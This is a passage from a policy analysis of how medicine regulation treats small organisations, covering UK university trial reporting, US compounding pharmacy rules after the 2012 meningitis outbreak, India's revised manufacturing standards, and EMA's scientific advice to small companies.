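The threat of a fine is a poor explanation for why small sponsors reported least. At $10,000 a day, reporting one trial a year late could cost its sponsor $3.65 million, which would be ruinous for a small institution and minor for a large drug company. If sponsors had taken the fines seriously, small ones should have been the most careful to report.

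Sponsors had good reason not to worry about fines. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any. An FDA official had told them in May 2018 that the agency's goal was "voluntary compliance". The agency also said it would concentrate on sponsors with a pattern of violations, among others. A large company may still fear upsetting the regulator that approves its drugs, but a university with nothing to sell doesn't have that fear.

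Reputation could explain more, because large drug companies are well known and campaigners watch them closely. But leading universities are also well known, and their reporting rates were among the worst. Nobody had published a complete ranking of EU sponsors until 2018, so a university's poor record did little harm to its reputation.

Goldacre and colleagues suspected that many small and non-commercial sponsors did not know about the duty to report results or had no procedure for spotting overdue trials. Responsibility was also often unclear. The sponsor is legally responsible, but the work usually falls to the lead researcher or an administrator, who may have changed jobs or retired since an old trial ended. Not knowing the rule is partly a shortage of capacity, since a specialist would have known it. But a letter may be enough to fix it, which costs much less than fixing a shortage of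 staff.

The Oxford team launched a public website that ranks sponsors and lists each overdue trial. This tracker only has to detect whether a trial has results, whereas graders of AI companies have to judge the quality of a safety framework. The website can embarrass a university, but it also gives the university's staff a list of the trials they need to fix.

### British universities after 2018

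British politicians soon added pressure. Bruckner (2018), writing for TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for the publication of trial results, reported that the universities minister and the government's chief scientific adviser had told universities to "sort out" their performance. In January 2019, the chairman of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote to universities and health service trusts. According to TranspariMED's *Why British universities are now racing to post their clinical trial results* (2019), he warned that any with results still missing by summer would have to explain themselves to the committee.

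King's College London raised its reporting rate from 18% to 93% within half a year, without a new law requiring it. To clear its backlog that quickly, the university must have either already had the resources or found them easily. Low priority and ignorance of the rule explain its earlier record better than a lasting shortage of resources does.

TranspariMED's *Fantastic news* (2019) describes how 27 universities replied to freedom of information requests. Most were adopting policies and procedures for publishing future results, and a large majority were also dealing with old trials. The replies are better evidence of new procedures than of new staff. The University of Oxford has published a suggestion that institutions also appoint dedicated staff for training and audits, and a senior "transparency officer" to help researchers. Such an officer would give a university the expertise that a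 large drug company already has.

Not every institution improved. TranspariMED (2019) reported that in October 2019 the committee prepared to question Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust, which lacked results for 66% of its due trials, and St George's, University of London, which lacked them for all 11 of its own. At 40 hours each, reporting the 11 trials at St George's would take one person about three months. TranspariMED's *When politicians talk clinical trials* (2019) also concluded from the hearing that uploading results was excessively complex. Simpler software might therefore have helped small institutions as much as another warning.

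The letters probably made a difference, but their effect is hard to separate from the public tracker's. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, reports that the campaign AllTrials used the tracker's data to update the committee on each university's progress. Goldacre co-founded AllTrials, and TranspariMED had lobbied the committee, so the main accounts of the success come from people who helped bring it about. However, anyone can check the public reporting rates.

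The improvement was also narrow. The committee's letters concerned drug trials (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022, *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*). Clinical Trials Arena, citing TranspariMED, reported that British universities had posted results for 62% of their due trials on the European register but lacked results for 97% of those due on the American one. Many trials of surgery, devices and psychological treatments cannot go on the European register. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* raises the concern that universities were improving only where the EU rules applied, although trials outside those rules greatly outnumber drug trials and can matter as much to patients.

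### The legal duty since April 2026

At the 2019 hearing, the committee's chair pressed the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics in England, to punish institutions that flouted the rules. The authority replied that financial penalties would require legislation, which it thought unlikely, and that it preferred to start with easier steps.

Parliament has changed the law, and since 28 April 2026 sponsors of drug trials in Britain have had to register a trial before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever is sooner. They must also publish a summary of the results within 12 months of completion and offer participants a version they can easily understand, according to the Health Research Authority.

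Before the law took effect, registration still varied between sponsors, more than twenty years after the editors' announcement. The Health Research Authority's *New clinical trial registration report published* describes plans to find out why and to support the sponsors that need help. It is too early to measure how well sponsors comply with the new deadline for results, because a trial that finished on the day the law took effect does not have to report until April 2027. The authority is also changing its rules for other kinds of trial to match the law, which could extend the universities' progress beyond drug trials.

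## Manufacturing standards and small drug producers in the United States and India

A university can report an overdue trial with a few days of work, but a drug maker may need to rebuild part of its factory to meet a higher manufacturing standard, and a small one may be unable to afford that. Both the United States and India had thousands of small producers that did not meet the standard large manufacturers followed. American pharmacies that mix drugs could choose whether to adopt a higher standard, first through private accreditation and, since 2013, also through federal registration. India made its new standard compulsory for all manufacturers but gave small ones more time.

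### What Good Manufacturing Practice costs a small plant

Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) is meant to build quality into a medicine while the factory makes it. India's health ministry, quoted in Medical Dialogues, describes GMP as control over materials, methods, machines, processes, staff and the factory environment. A manufacturer has to check its ingredients, keep different products from contaminating each other, record each step and test samples from every batch. Many of these steps cost nearly the same however much the plant makes. If testing a batch costs $500, a factory that makes 100,000 vials at a time pays half a cent per vial, while a pharmacy that makes 100 vials pays $5. A ventilation system for a sterile room also costs about the same to install whether the room is in use one day a week or five.

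GMP does not fit a pharmacist who mixes one dose for one patient, because testing the dose would use it up. American law therefore exempts traditional pharmacy mixing from GMP.

### American compounding pharmacies before 2012

A pharmacist who compounds a drug mixes or alters ingredients to suit a particular patient, for example by turning a pill into a liquid for a child. *Drug Compounding* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives industry estimates that about 7,500 community pharmacies specialised in compounding and that about 3,000 of them made sterile drugs such as injections. Sterile drugs are the most dangerous to make badly because an injection can carry bacteria or fungi straight into the body.

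Some of these pharmacies had come to operate much like drug manufacturers. *The Case for Clarifying FDA Authority* (2013), a report by staff of the US Senate's health committee, found that dozens and possibly hundreds of companies were making large batches for national sale. Hospitals wanted these drugs partly because the usual versions had run short. GAO cited a government survey which found that 92% of hospitals used sterile compounded drugs, and that 77% of those hospitals bought some from an outside pharmacy.

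State pharmacy boards were still the main regulators of large compounders, as they were of neighbourhood pharmacies. Congress had tried to define the limits of compounding in 1997, but the Supreme Court struck down part of the law in 2002, and appeals courts disagreed about whether the rest was valid. The FDA needed 11 warrants to enter compounders' premises between 2002 and 2012. It planned to use the equivalent of two full-time investigators to inspect compounding pharmacies in the 2012 fiscal year.

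The FDA mostly did not follow up on the problems it found. GAO counted 194 inspections between February 2002 and May 2012, all in response to complaints or reports of harm. The agency sent at least 31 warning letters afterwards but took no enforcement action against any of the 31 pharmacies.

### Voluntary accreditation

Several pharmacy organisations set up the Pharmacy Compounding Accreditation Board in 2004. According to Drug Topics' *More compounding pharmacies seek accreditation*, they were responding to criticism that compounding was unregulated and hoped to avoid mandatory standards. To get the board's seal, a pharmacy had to show that it trained its staff continually, bought ingredients from appropriate suppliers, documented its procedures and followed the compounding standards of the US Pharmacopeia, a scientific nonprofit. One of these standards, USP 797, covers sterile drugs.

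The board accredited its first pharmacy in September 2006 and hoped to reach 300 by the end of 2008. By October 2012 it had accredited only 162, or about 2% of the 7,500 specialist compounding pharmacies, according to the Washington Post article summarised in KFF Health News' *Most Compounding Pharmacies Are Not Accredited*. Even if all 162 had been sterile compounders, they would have been only about 5% of all sterile compounders.

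Pharmacies had little to gain from accreditation. Hospitals and doctors often did not ask for it, and many seemed not to know it existed. The American Medical Association wanted state boards to require accreditation, but American Medical News (2012) reported that no state did. California offered one of the few legal rewards by exempting some accredited pharmacies from the licence it required for making sterile injections.

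Some small pharmacies may also have lacked the staff to prepare for accreditation, and a pharmacy that mostly mixes skin creams may have seen little point in it. But capacity could explain the whole pattern only if nearly all the large-scale compounders were among the 2%, and at least two of the most important ones had the means and still made unsafe drugs.

### The New England Compounding Center

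In 2012 the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy, sold about 17,000 vials of a contaminated steroid to customers in 23 states. Doctors injected the drug, often near the spine, to relieve pain. *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis and Other Infections*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists 753 people with fungal infections, 64 of whom died.

Many survivors were ill for a long time. *Update on Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Infections Associated with Contaminated Methylprednisolone Injections*, by McCotter, Smith and colleagues, reports that doctors considered only 42% of the 455 patients followed to be cured a year after diagnosis. The last of the 753 patients developed meningitis 26 months after an injection, and the researchers were unsure whether the steroid had caused it.

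The company had never obtained accreditation, but it had also broken rules that applied with or without it. The Senate HELP Committee found at least 52 reports of harm or defects involving the company's products between 2002 and 2012. The FDA had sent it a warning letter, and the Massachusetts pharmacy board had reached a formal settlement with it, but neither stopped it from selling unsafe drugs.

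After the outbreak, inspectors found that the company's own monitoring had detected too much mould or bacteria 61 times between January and August 2012. The company therefore had the equipment and staff to detect the danger but kept selling, which is hard to explain by a lack of capacity.

The same owners also ran Ameridose, a larger compounder whose products were available to a purchasing group with 3,000 member hospitals. In 2008, FDA investigators found that Ameridose shipped drugs without waiting for sterility test results. The FDA drafted a warning letter, spent months arguing over one sentence, and then dropped the letter because the inspection was more than a year old.

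Voluntary accreditation could have prevented the outbreak only if hospitals and clinics had refused to buy from unaccredited pharmacies. An honest accreditor would probably have rejected the New England Compounding Center, but the company could have kept selling without accreditation.

Other compounders had serious problems too. In early 2013, the FDA inspected 31 pharmacies it had chosen as high-risk because of their history, so they were probably worse than average. It reported objectionable conditions at 30 of them, and the other did not make sterile drugs. Massachusetts inspectors made surprise visits to 37 compounders, and only four passed, according to Retinal Physician's *How an Outbreak Changed Compounding Pharmacies*.

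Interest in accreditation rose after the outbreak. By June 2013 the board had accredited 176 pharmacies, and another 124 had applied. By August 2016 it had accredited 445, only about 6% of the estimated 7,500 specialist pharmacies. The standards had been available for years, so the rise probably came more from frightened customers and regulators than from pharmacies learning something new.

### The 2013 law

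Congress passed the Drug Quality and Security Act in November 2013. It created a new type of producer, the outsourcing facility, which registers with the FDA, follows GMP, reports harm from its drugs and accepts regular federal inspections. In return, it can make sterile drugs in advance and sell them to hospitals without a prescription for each patient. Any other compounder needs a prescription for an identified patient to stay exempt from GMP.

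Registration is therefore voluntary, but a company that wants to supply hospitals in bulk has a strong commercial reason to register. The older accreditation scheme gave companies no comparable reason to join.

Hospitals reinforced this incentive. Brennan (2019), in *Hospitals Rely on FDA-Designated Outsourcing Facilities for Compounded Drugs, OIG Finds*, reported on a study by the health department's inspector general. Among hospitals that bought compounded drugs from outside suppliers without naming a patient, 89% bought them only from registered facilities. Seven years earlier, many buyers had not known about accreditation.

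Few small firms have registered as outsourcing facilities. The FDA expects 87 facilities in the 2027 fiscal year, including eight small businesses that pay a reduced fee, according to Lachman Consultants' *503B Outsourcing Facility Fee Rates for FY 2027* (2026). Other small firms may have missed the deadline for requesting the discount, but even all 87 facilities are few compared with the thousands of compounding pharmacies. It is reasonable for most of these pharmacies not to register, because they fill individual prescriptions and don't need to make large batches.

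### Whether the safest compounders registered

If the safest compounders were the ones that registered as outsourcing facilities, inspectors should have found fewer problems at those facilities than at other compounders. GAO's *Drug Compounding* (2016) gives counts for both groups, which are used to calculate the shares below. FDA staff issue a Form 483 after an inspection if they saw conditions that may break the law, and the agency can follow up with a warning letter if it finds significant violations.

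| Measure | Outsourcing facilities, March 2014 to April 2016 | Other compounders, May 2012 to April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 75 | 265 |
| Sites inspected | 59 | 210 |
| Inspections prompted by a complaint or reported problem | 8% | 46% |
| Inspections that led to a Form 483 | 85% | 86% |
| Inspected sites that received a warning letter | 41% | 39% |
| Voluntary recalls | 15 | 72 |

Outsourcing facilities and other compounders received Form 483s and warning letters at nearly the same rates. But the FDA often inspected the other compounders because somebody had reported a problem, so the ones it inspected were probably worse than the average unregistered pharmacy. Outsourcing facilities did about as badly even though most of their inspections were routine, which suggests that registration did not attract an especially safe group.

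However, outsourcing facilities had to meet a stricter standard, so an inspector could cite one for lacking a GMP procedure that an ordinary pharmacy did not need. Until August 2016, inspectors sometimes also cited ordinary pharmacies for GMP failings, which makes the comparison even less clear. The FDA knew about only a small percentage of the thousands of pharmacies that compound drugs, so nobody can calculate a rate for the whole group.

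Companies seem to have registered mainly because of what they sold. A pharmacy that made large batches for hospitals needed the new status whether or not its sterile rooms were clean, so registration differed from the usual selection effect, in which safer companies are more likely to join.

Some companies left quickly. By May 2016, 91 facilities had registered, but only 60 had an active registration that July. FDA officials told GAO that many had withdrawn before the agency scheduled an inspection. Some may have feared the result, while others may have decided that complying with GMP cost more than the hospital business was worth.

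A better test would compare each company's recalls and contamination results before and after it registered with those of similar companies that stayed out.

### Registration without inspection

Registration can mislead buyers if the regulator does not inspect. Before the 2013 law, some compounders registered with the FDA as drug manufacturers, but the agency did not routinely inspect them. Ten of the 31 high-risk pharmacies the FDA visited in 2013 had registered this way. Eight of the ten belonged to two larger companies, both of which advertised online that they were FDA-registered.

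The new system has a similar weakness. A facility can start selling before its first inspection. The FDA aims to inspect within two months of registration, but the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *What is a 503B outsourcing facility* found that the agency had inspected essentially none of the facilities that registered in the previous two years.

A 2026 study in the Journal of the American Pharmacists Association looked at 48 facilities that registered between January 2020 and April 2025. *Study finds “infrequent inspections” and widespread noncompliance in FDA 503B oversight* (Partnership for Safe Medicines, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only 11 of them and found several objectionable conditions at each. The study's author sits on the board of the Partnership, which campaigns for stricter control of medicines. The pandemic disrupted inspections for part of the period, which may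 explain some of the delay in inspecting facilities.

Hospitals can check a supplier's record in FDA's *Registered Outsourcing Facilities*, which gives the date of each facility's last inspection and shows whether that inspection led to a Form 483 or a recall. A hospital learns much more from these entries than from the fact that a supplier is on the list.

### Access to compounded drugs

The 2013 law may also have made some drugs harder to get. A doctor who keeps a compounded drug in the office for urgent use can't always wait for a prescription in a patient's name. In 2016, 27 states allowed pharmacies to supply drugs for office use, but under the FDA's draft guidance only outsourcing facilities could do so. Regulators in 30 states told GAO they had heard concerns about this, and regulators in 23 states reported worries about patients losing access to drugs they needed.

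The concern about access is greatest for drugs that few patients use. An outsourcing facility has little reason to set up a GMP process for a product that sells 50 doses a year, and a local pharmacy would need a separate prescription for each dose. The FDA replied that the prescription rule distinguishes pharmacies from manufacturers, and asked doctors to report cases where they could not get a drug.

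These are reports of concern, and nobody has measured how many patients went without drugs. Only one state collected data on the number of compounded prescriptions or the volume of compounded drugs, so there was no baseline.

### India's revised Schedule M

India has about 10,500 drug manufacturing units, roughly 8,500 of them micro, small or medium-sized. Its good manufacturing practice rules, in Schedule M of the Drugs Rules, were already compulsory when the government published a revised version in December 2023 that is closer to the World Health Organization's standard.

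Only about 2,000 of the 8,500 small units, or roughly a quarter, held a WHO GMP certificate, according to India Briefing's *India Extends GMP Compliance Deadline to December 2025*. That is still a far higher share than the 2% of American compounders that had accreditation in 2012. Exports are a likely reason, because India sells medicines to many low- and middle-income countries that expect the certificate. A plant that sold only in India had less reason to get one.

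The revised rules require manufacturers to improve their plant and equipment and set up a formal quality system. According to Himtimes' *Small pharma units in Himachal shut shop*, they must review the quality of each product, protect their records from tampering and track side effects. Some of this work is paperwork, but inspectors have found serious faults in ventilation systems, which are expensive to replace.

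### Extra time and money for small manufacturers

Large manufacturers had to comply with the new rules from 28 June 2024, six months after the government published them. Small manufacturers, those with an annual turnover of up to 2.5 billion rupees (roughly $28 million), asked for more time to improve their buildings, train staff and find money. According to India Medtoday's *Health ministry extends Schedule M for pharma sector*, they had three months from 11 February 2025 to submit a plan for upgrading, and those that did had until 31 December 2025 to comply.

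The government gave extra time only to firms that submitted a plan, which was a sensible way to separate those that intended to comply from those that were only waiting. Writing a plan costs far less than rebuilding a factory, so construction costs could hardly explain a firm's failure to submit one.

The Department of Pharmaceuticals also refunds part of a small manufacturer's spending on upgrades, up to 10 million rupees per unit, under a scheme it revised in 2024. Himtimes reports that an upgrade often costs several times that amount. If an upgrade costs 50 million rupees, the maximum refund would cover a fifth of it. The full cost would be 2% of a year's sales for a firm with a turnover of 2.5 billion rupees and an entire year's sales for a firm with a turnover of 50 million, yet both got the same deadline. Another year helps a firm that can borrow or save the money, but does little for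 one that sells too few medicines to ever recover the cost.

Regulators had inspected more than 800 manufacturing units by early 2025, before the small firms' deadline, according to BW Healthcare World's *Government Extends Schedule M Deadline for MSME Pharma Units*. The regulators reported that small firms were aware of GMP and making progress. But shortly before the deadline, Koul's *Health ministry unlikely to extend Schedule M GMP deadline for MSME pharma* described thousands of small manufacturers as still struggling to meet the rules.

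### The cough syrup deaths of 2025

In September 2025, children in the state of Madhya Pradesh died after taking toxic cough syrup from a factory in Chennai. By the middle of October, more than 20 had died. The poison was diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical that can contaminate the solvents in syrups.

Industry groups had asked for another extension, warning that compliance costs could bankrupt small companies, but the national regulator refused after the deaths. On 7 November it told every state to inspect its drug factories, report monthly and take strict action against factories that did not comply, according to Sakshi Post's *Centre sets Jan 1 deadline for states*. The revised rules have applied to all manufacturers since 1 January 2026, and Laafon's *CDSCO Revised Schedule M* lists no further extension.

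The children died during the extra year that small manufacturers had received, but the evidence does not establish that the delay caused their deaths. The older Schedule M was already binding, and an earlier deadline would have helped only if inspectors had enforced it at that factory. Large manufacturers can also use contaminated solvents if they do not test them.

Testing a solvent for diethylene glycol costs much less than replacing a ventilation system. A small firm that couldn't afford to meet all of Schedule M could still have afforded this test. Regulators could therefore have given small firms extra time for building work while requiring proof of solvent tests immediately.

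In November 2026, the regulator added a separate check of this kind by making digital clearance compulsory for every batch of high-risk solvents (Business Standard, *CDSCO mandates digital batch-wise clearance for high-risk pharma solvents*, 2026). Manufacturers fear that this will cause delays and disrupt supply.

### Inspections and closures in Himachal Pradesh

The northern state of Himachal Pradesh, a centre of India's drug industry, gives some idea of how small plants responded. Himtimes reports these figures from the months after the deadline:

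- The state had 655 drug manufacturing units, and 116 had applied for the required upgrades.
- Regulators were examining nearly 400 small and medium-sized units.
- Inspectors had visited 270 units since November 2025, out of 360 they planned to visit.
- About 70 of these were not operating, and 10 to 12 firms had given up their licences.

The 70 idle units were about a quarter of those inspected, but the new rules did not necessarily close all of them permanently. Some had stopped voluntarily while they upgraded, and regulators had ordered others to stop. Some may have been idle for years, and the report gives no earlier count for comparison.

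The low number of applications is also hard to interpret, because large firms and those that already met the WHO standard had no need to apply. But 116 applications is well below the number of small and medium-sized units that regulators were examining, so many small firms probably neither complied nor asked for more time. They may have lacked the money or expected another extension.

The state's plants did have problems worth fixing. Himtimes reports that 37% of samples from Himachal manufacturers failed quality tests in one recent monthly alert, for faults such as microbes, particles in injections and the wrong dose. One month's samples don't reliably show the quality of all the medicines the state makes, particularly if inspectors target suspicious products.

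### Rules that did not suit some products

Indian disinfectant makers argued that parts of the revised Schedule M were irrelevant to them and would only raise their costs. India's top technical advisory board on drugs agreed in February 2026 and recommended keeping older exemptions for disinfectant fluids, medical gases and empty gelatin capsules, according to Business Standard's *Drug regulator may retain GMP relaxations in Schedule M for select products*. The government published a draft of the change in November, as reported in Prokerala's *Govt proposes pharma distribution norms* (2026).

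These exemptions depend on the product, so a large maker of disinfectant benefits as much as a small one. They are easier to defend on safety grounds than an exemption based on turnover, since a contaminated injection is just as dangerous from a small plant as from a large one. But they came almost a year after the deadline for small firms, and some of those firms may already have spent money on changes they did not need.

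The dispute over penalties continues. Kumar (2026) reported in the Hindi-language newspaper Nai Dunia in December that Laghu Udyog Bharati, an association of small industries, had written to the prime minister about a proposal to tighten the rules. The association objects that the government could suspend a manufacturer's licence over a minor fault. A one-month suspension would probably hurt a company with a single plant much more than one that can move production elsewhere.

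### What the two policies cost

The American approach let small pharmacies keep mixing individual medicines without the cost of GMP. But before 2013 it also let companies producing drugs on a factory scale avoid GMP, and the 2012 outbreak showed how dangerous that could be. The outbreak is weaker evidence against voluntary standards in general, because regulators had failed for ten years to act on violations of binding rules. A compulsory standard enforced by the same two investigators might not have stopped the New England Compounding Center either.

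India's approach covered the firms that would never have volunteered. Its main safety weakness was that, for two years, small plants could still sell medicines made under the old rules. It could also reduce the drug supply more than America's approach, because an Indian plant that fails to comply has to stop making drugs, while an American pharmacy that does not register can still fill individual prescriptions.

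There is still no good measure of how these closures have affected patients. Ten to 12 surrendered licences are about 2% of the plants in Himachal Pradesh, but the number of closed plants does not show how many patients lost a medicine. Patients may notice nothing if another manufacturer makes the same tablet, but closing the only supplier of a cheap drug to rural clinics could cause a shortage.

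It is also too early to tell whether either reform has made medicines safer. The FDA tested compounded drugs in 2001 and 2006, and about a third failed at least one quality test each time. Repeating those tests on drugs from registered and unregistered compounders would provide much better evidence than counting registrations. India could buy random samples of the same medicines every year and compare failure rates for those made by small plants that upgraded and those made by plants that already met the WHO standard in 2023.

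## Regulators' non-binding advice to small medicine and device companies

India gave small drug factories extra time and part of the money for an upgrade. A company developing its first medicine often has a different problem, which is not knowing whether its planned trial will satisfy a regulator. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses applications to sell medicines in the European Union, will answer that question before the trial begins if the company asks. In the United States, medical device makers can volunteer for an FDA-supported programme in which outside appraisers assess how well a company runs its operations.

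### How the European agency advises a company

A company that wants scientific advice sends EMA its development plan, with a list of questions and its own proposed answers. It might ask whether a trial includes enough patients, or whether it compares the new drug with the right existing treatment. According to EMA's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance*, two members of an expert working party then take charge of the request, and each forms a team of assessors from national drug agencies. The teams write reports for the whole working party to discuss. If the experts disagree with the plan, they may meet the company and suggest alternatives. EMA's committee on human medicines then adopts a final answer. According to Gravanis (2024), in *EMA Scientific Advice*, the procedure takes 40 days, or 70 if it includes a meeting.

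EMA's advice binds neither the agency nor the company. EMA comments only on plans and does not judge results in advance, so a company can follow every recommendation and still fail because its drug does not work. A company can also reject the advice and apply anyway, but it has good reason to listen because the committee that adopts the advice later judges the application. In *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews*, Regnström (2017) told small companies that the advice reflects the standards of evidence the committee will apply.

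### Fee reductions for small companies

A 2005 EU regulation created an office at EMA for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees. The office answers questions about the rules, runs training and arranges free translation of product information. In 2025, 1,922 SMEs were registered, and 38% of them had fewer than ten employees (EMA, 2026).

SMEs pay 10% of the normal fee for advice, and nothing if the medicine has orphan status, which the EU grants to medicines for rare diseases. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)721* (2022) proposed a fee of €98,400 for a request covering manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal tests, and clinical trials, of which an SME would pay €9,840. Legislators later agreed to increase the fees for advice, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament seal a compromise*.

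EMA also gives SMEs a financial reason to follow its non-binding scientific advice. According to EMA's *Financial advantages of SME status*, an SME does not have to pay the fee for a marketing application until it knows the outcome. If the application fails, EMA can waive the fee, but only if the company took the advice into account. Under EMA's *Fees for human medicines*, a small firm cannot claim the reductions if it is applying under a contract with a larger company.

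These discounts do not cover the cost of acting on the advice. Suppose EMA recommends adding 200 patients to a trial, at €20,000 each. The SME saves about €89,000 on the advice but must spend another €4 million on the trial. India's subsidy, by contrast, refunded part of the cost of the upgrade itself.

### How many small companies use the help

EMA reports that SMEs made 710 of the 3,085 requests for scientific advice (23%) between 2021 and 2025, and 36% of the requests for protocol assistance, the form of advice for orphan medicines. SMEs account for about 20% of initial marketing applications, so they seem to ask for advice at least as often as larger companies, relative to the number of medicines they bring forward. The trade magazine PharmTech reported that 64% of SMEs working on new medicines sought advice in the four years to 2014.

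EMA also surveyed small companies about its support, mainly by writing to about 1,800 current and former SMEs on its register. EMA's *Outcome of SME Office survey on the implementation of the SME regulation* (2025) reports 266 responses. Among respondents, 60% had made at least some use of the newsletter and 54% of the written user guide, compared with 37% for regulatory assistance and 31% for briefing meetings. The figure for briefing meetings is surprisingly high, because EMA's *2024 SME office annual report* records only three that year, along with 246 cases of direct help by phone, email or video call. Respondents may have been thinking of earlier years, and the survey probably attracted the office's most active users.

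In the survey, 58% of respondents wanted EMA to revise or expand its regulatory assistance at least to some extent, more than for any other service. Most thought the newsletter needed little or no change. Written material reached more companies than individual help did, but companies were more interested in additional individual help.

### Approval rates with and without advice

While working for EMA, Regnström led an analysis of 188 marketing applications decided between 2004 and 2007, of which 137 (73%) succeeded. The analysis gives a single odds ratio of 2.96 for company size, which probably means that the odds of approval roughly tripled with each step from small to medium-sized to large.

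The researchers also judged whether companies had followed advice on the main outcome, comparison treatment and statistical methods of their main trials. Their odds ratios and totals imply the following numbers of successful applications.

| Advice on the three features | Applications | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Received and followed | 39 | 38 (97%) |
| Received but not followed | 20 | 6 (30%) |
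| None | 129 | 93 (72%) |

Asking for advice made no measurable difference on its own. Companies that followed it did much better than those that never asked, and companies that ignored it did much worse. The odds ratio for following advice, 14.7, is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 2 to 111) because only one application in that group failed.

Small companies were less likely to ask, and much less likely to do what EMA recommended.

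| Company size | Asked for advice | Followed it, among those that received it |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 26% | 25% |
| Medium-sized | 33% | 60% |
| Large | 46% | 84% |

Lack of money is one possible explanation, since small companies have more trouble paying for larger or longer trials. The advice may also have been a poor fit for some of their products. Small companies often develop orphan drugs, and companies followed the advice for only 38% of orphan drugs, compared with 77% of others. Even a company with plenty of money may be unable to recruit 500 patients with a disease that affects 2,000 people in Europe.

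*Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (2015), by Hofer, Jakobsson, Zafiropoulos and colleagues, looked at what companies did after receiving advice. Of 232 applications with an outcome between 2008 and 2012, companies had received relevant advice on 143, and the researchers could judge compliance for 118 of those. The agency had found two-thirds of the 118 original trial plans inadequate.

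| Original plan | What the company did | Applications | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | kept to it | 38 | 32 (84%) |
| Inadequate | changed it as advised | 50 | 43 (86%) |
| Inadequate | did not change it as advised | 29 | 12 (41%) |

The one remaining company had an acceptable plan but changed its main outcome measure, and still succeeded. Across all 232 applications, 74% of those with advice succeeded, compared with 70% of those without it, so seeking advice made little difference on its own.

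### Whether following the advice caused the approvals

*It pays to seek EMA advice, analysis shows; the earlier, the better* (Moran, 2015) reports that the study by Hofer and colleagues aimed to show cause and effect. The study's best evidence comes from the 79 companies whose plans were inadequate. Those that changed their plans succeeded about twice as often as those that did not, and a better original plan cannot explain the difference.

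Better management might explain it, though. The study also counted the major objections EMA raised when it assessed each application.

| Average major objections per application | Followed advice | Did not follow advice |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing quality and pre-clinical tests | 1.64 | 4.25 |
| Clinical efficacy | 2.66 | 3.91 |
| Clinical safety | 0.86 | 1.42 |
| Total | 5.16 | 9.58 |

The researchers measured compliance only on clinical trial design. A better trial design should reduce objections about efficacy, but it cannot fix a manufacturing fault. Yet almost 60% of the gap in objections came from manufacturing quality and pre-clinical tests. This suggests that companies that followed the advice were better run or had more money in general. Some of them may have asked for manufacturing advice at the same time, which would weaken this argument.

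Companies were also more likely to comply if they asked for advice before their main trials. Of these, 22% did not comply, compared with 36% of those that asked while the trials were under way. A company that has already enrolled patients can't easily change the treatment it is comparing its drug with. Companies may also have asked late because they were inexperienced or in a hurry to raise money from investors, and either could hurt their applications in other ways.

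A drug's prospects could affect compliance too. A company with promising early results can raise money for the larger trial EMA recommends, while one with disappointing results may run a cheap trial instead. The first company would be more likely to succeed even if the advice had no effect.

Both studies also leave out medicines that never reached an application. If EMA's advice persuaded a company to abandon a hopeless drug, patients and investors would benefit, but the success rates would not show it.

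The adviser also later judges the application, so part of the association probably exists because companies learned what the committee wanted and provided it. That helps a company, but it doesn't prove that the resulting medicine was any better. EMA staff carried out both studies, and in the earlier one they judged compliance retrospectively, so they may have known which applications had succeeded. However, the committee doesn't simply reward companies for following advice, since it approved 12 of the 29 medicines whose developers had left inadequate plans unchanged.

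The studies still show that many companies plan trials that would not give a regulator the evidence it needs, and that these plans can be corrected before the trial starts. Applications that followed the advice took 61 fewer days to assess on average. It remains uncertain how much of the difference in approvals came from the advice.

EMA could test this by offering extra help to randomly chosen SMEs when they register. Researchers could also compare companies just below and just above the limit of 250 employees, since only the smaller ones get the 90% discount, but there may be too few applications near the limit for a clear answer.

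### Whether advice closes the gap for small companies

In his 2024 talk, Gravanis told SMEs that following advice raises their chances of success to the level of large drug companies. The published evidence for this is thin. For the applications from 2004 to 2007, the totals imply that at most about four from small companies had followed the advice. Company size still predicted success after the researchers accounted for compliance. The figures and tables from Hofer and colleagues do not separate companies by size. Gravanis also cited unpublished EMA data from 2013 to 2019.

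More recent figures do not show whether following the advice helps. SMEs succeeded in 64% of their applications for human medicines between 2021 and 2025, but EMA does not compare SMEs that followed advice with those that did not. The 2024 success rate of 87.5% was based on only eight outcomes.

Several rounds of advice may help more than one. *EMA Says Complying With its Scientific Advice Raises Likelihood of Approval* (Mezher, 2015) describes a report, commissioned by Deerfield and EuropaBio, which found that applications with several rounds of advice were approved more often than those with one or none. But a company that returns several times has survived for years and kept raising money, so it was probably stronger to begin with.

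### The American programme for device makers

The FDA's Voluntary Improvement Program assesses how a device maker works, whereas EMA advises on the plan for a particular product. According to FDA's *Voluntary Improvement Program*, the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC) runs the FDA programme, which grew out of a 2018 pilot at manufacturing sites.

Outside appraisers compare a company's practices with a version of the Capability Maturity Model Integration, a general model of how well an organisation manages its work. The appraisal covers 11 areas, including planning and estimating, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. According to CMMI Institute's *What is the Voluntary Improvement Program?*, the appraisers talk to staff, watch demonstrations of the company's systems and tour its sites. The company then gets an account of its strengths and weaknesses.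 RegDesk's *FDA guidance on fostering medical device improvement* says the appraisal takes place within 90 days of enrolment and is followed by quarterly check-ins.

The appraisal does not replace an FDA inspection, but a company's inspection record affects whether it can join. A company with problems that the FDA expects it to correct voluntarily is eligible. If the problems were serious enough for official action, the company must first fix them and the FDA must confirm this in a follow-up inspection. Start-ups and companies without an inspection record have to ask whether they qualify. According to the CMMI Institute, participants in the pilot paid $5,000 a year plus the cost of the appraisal. This would be a minor expense for most established manufacturers.

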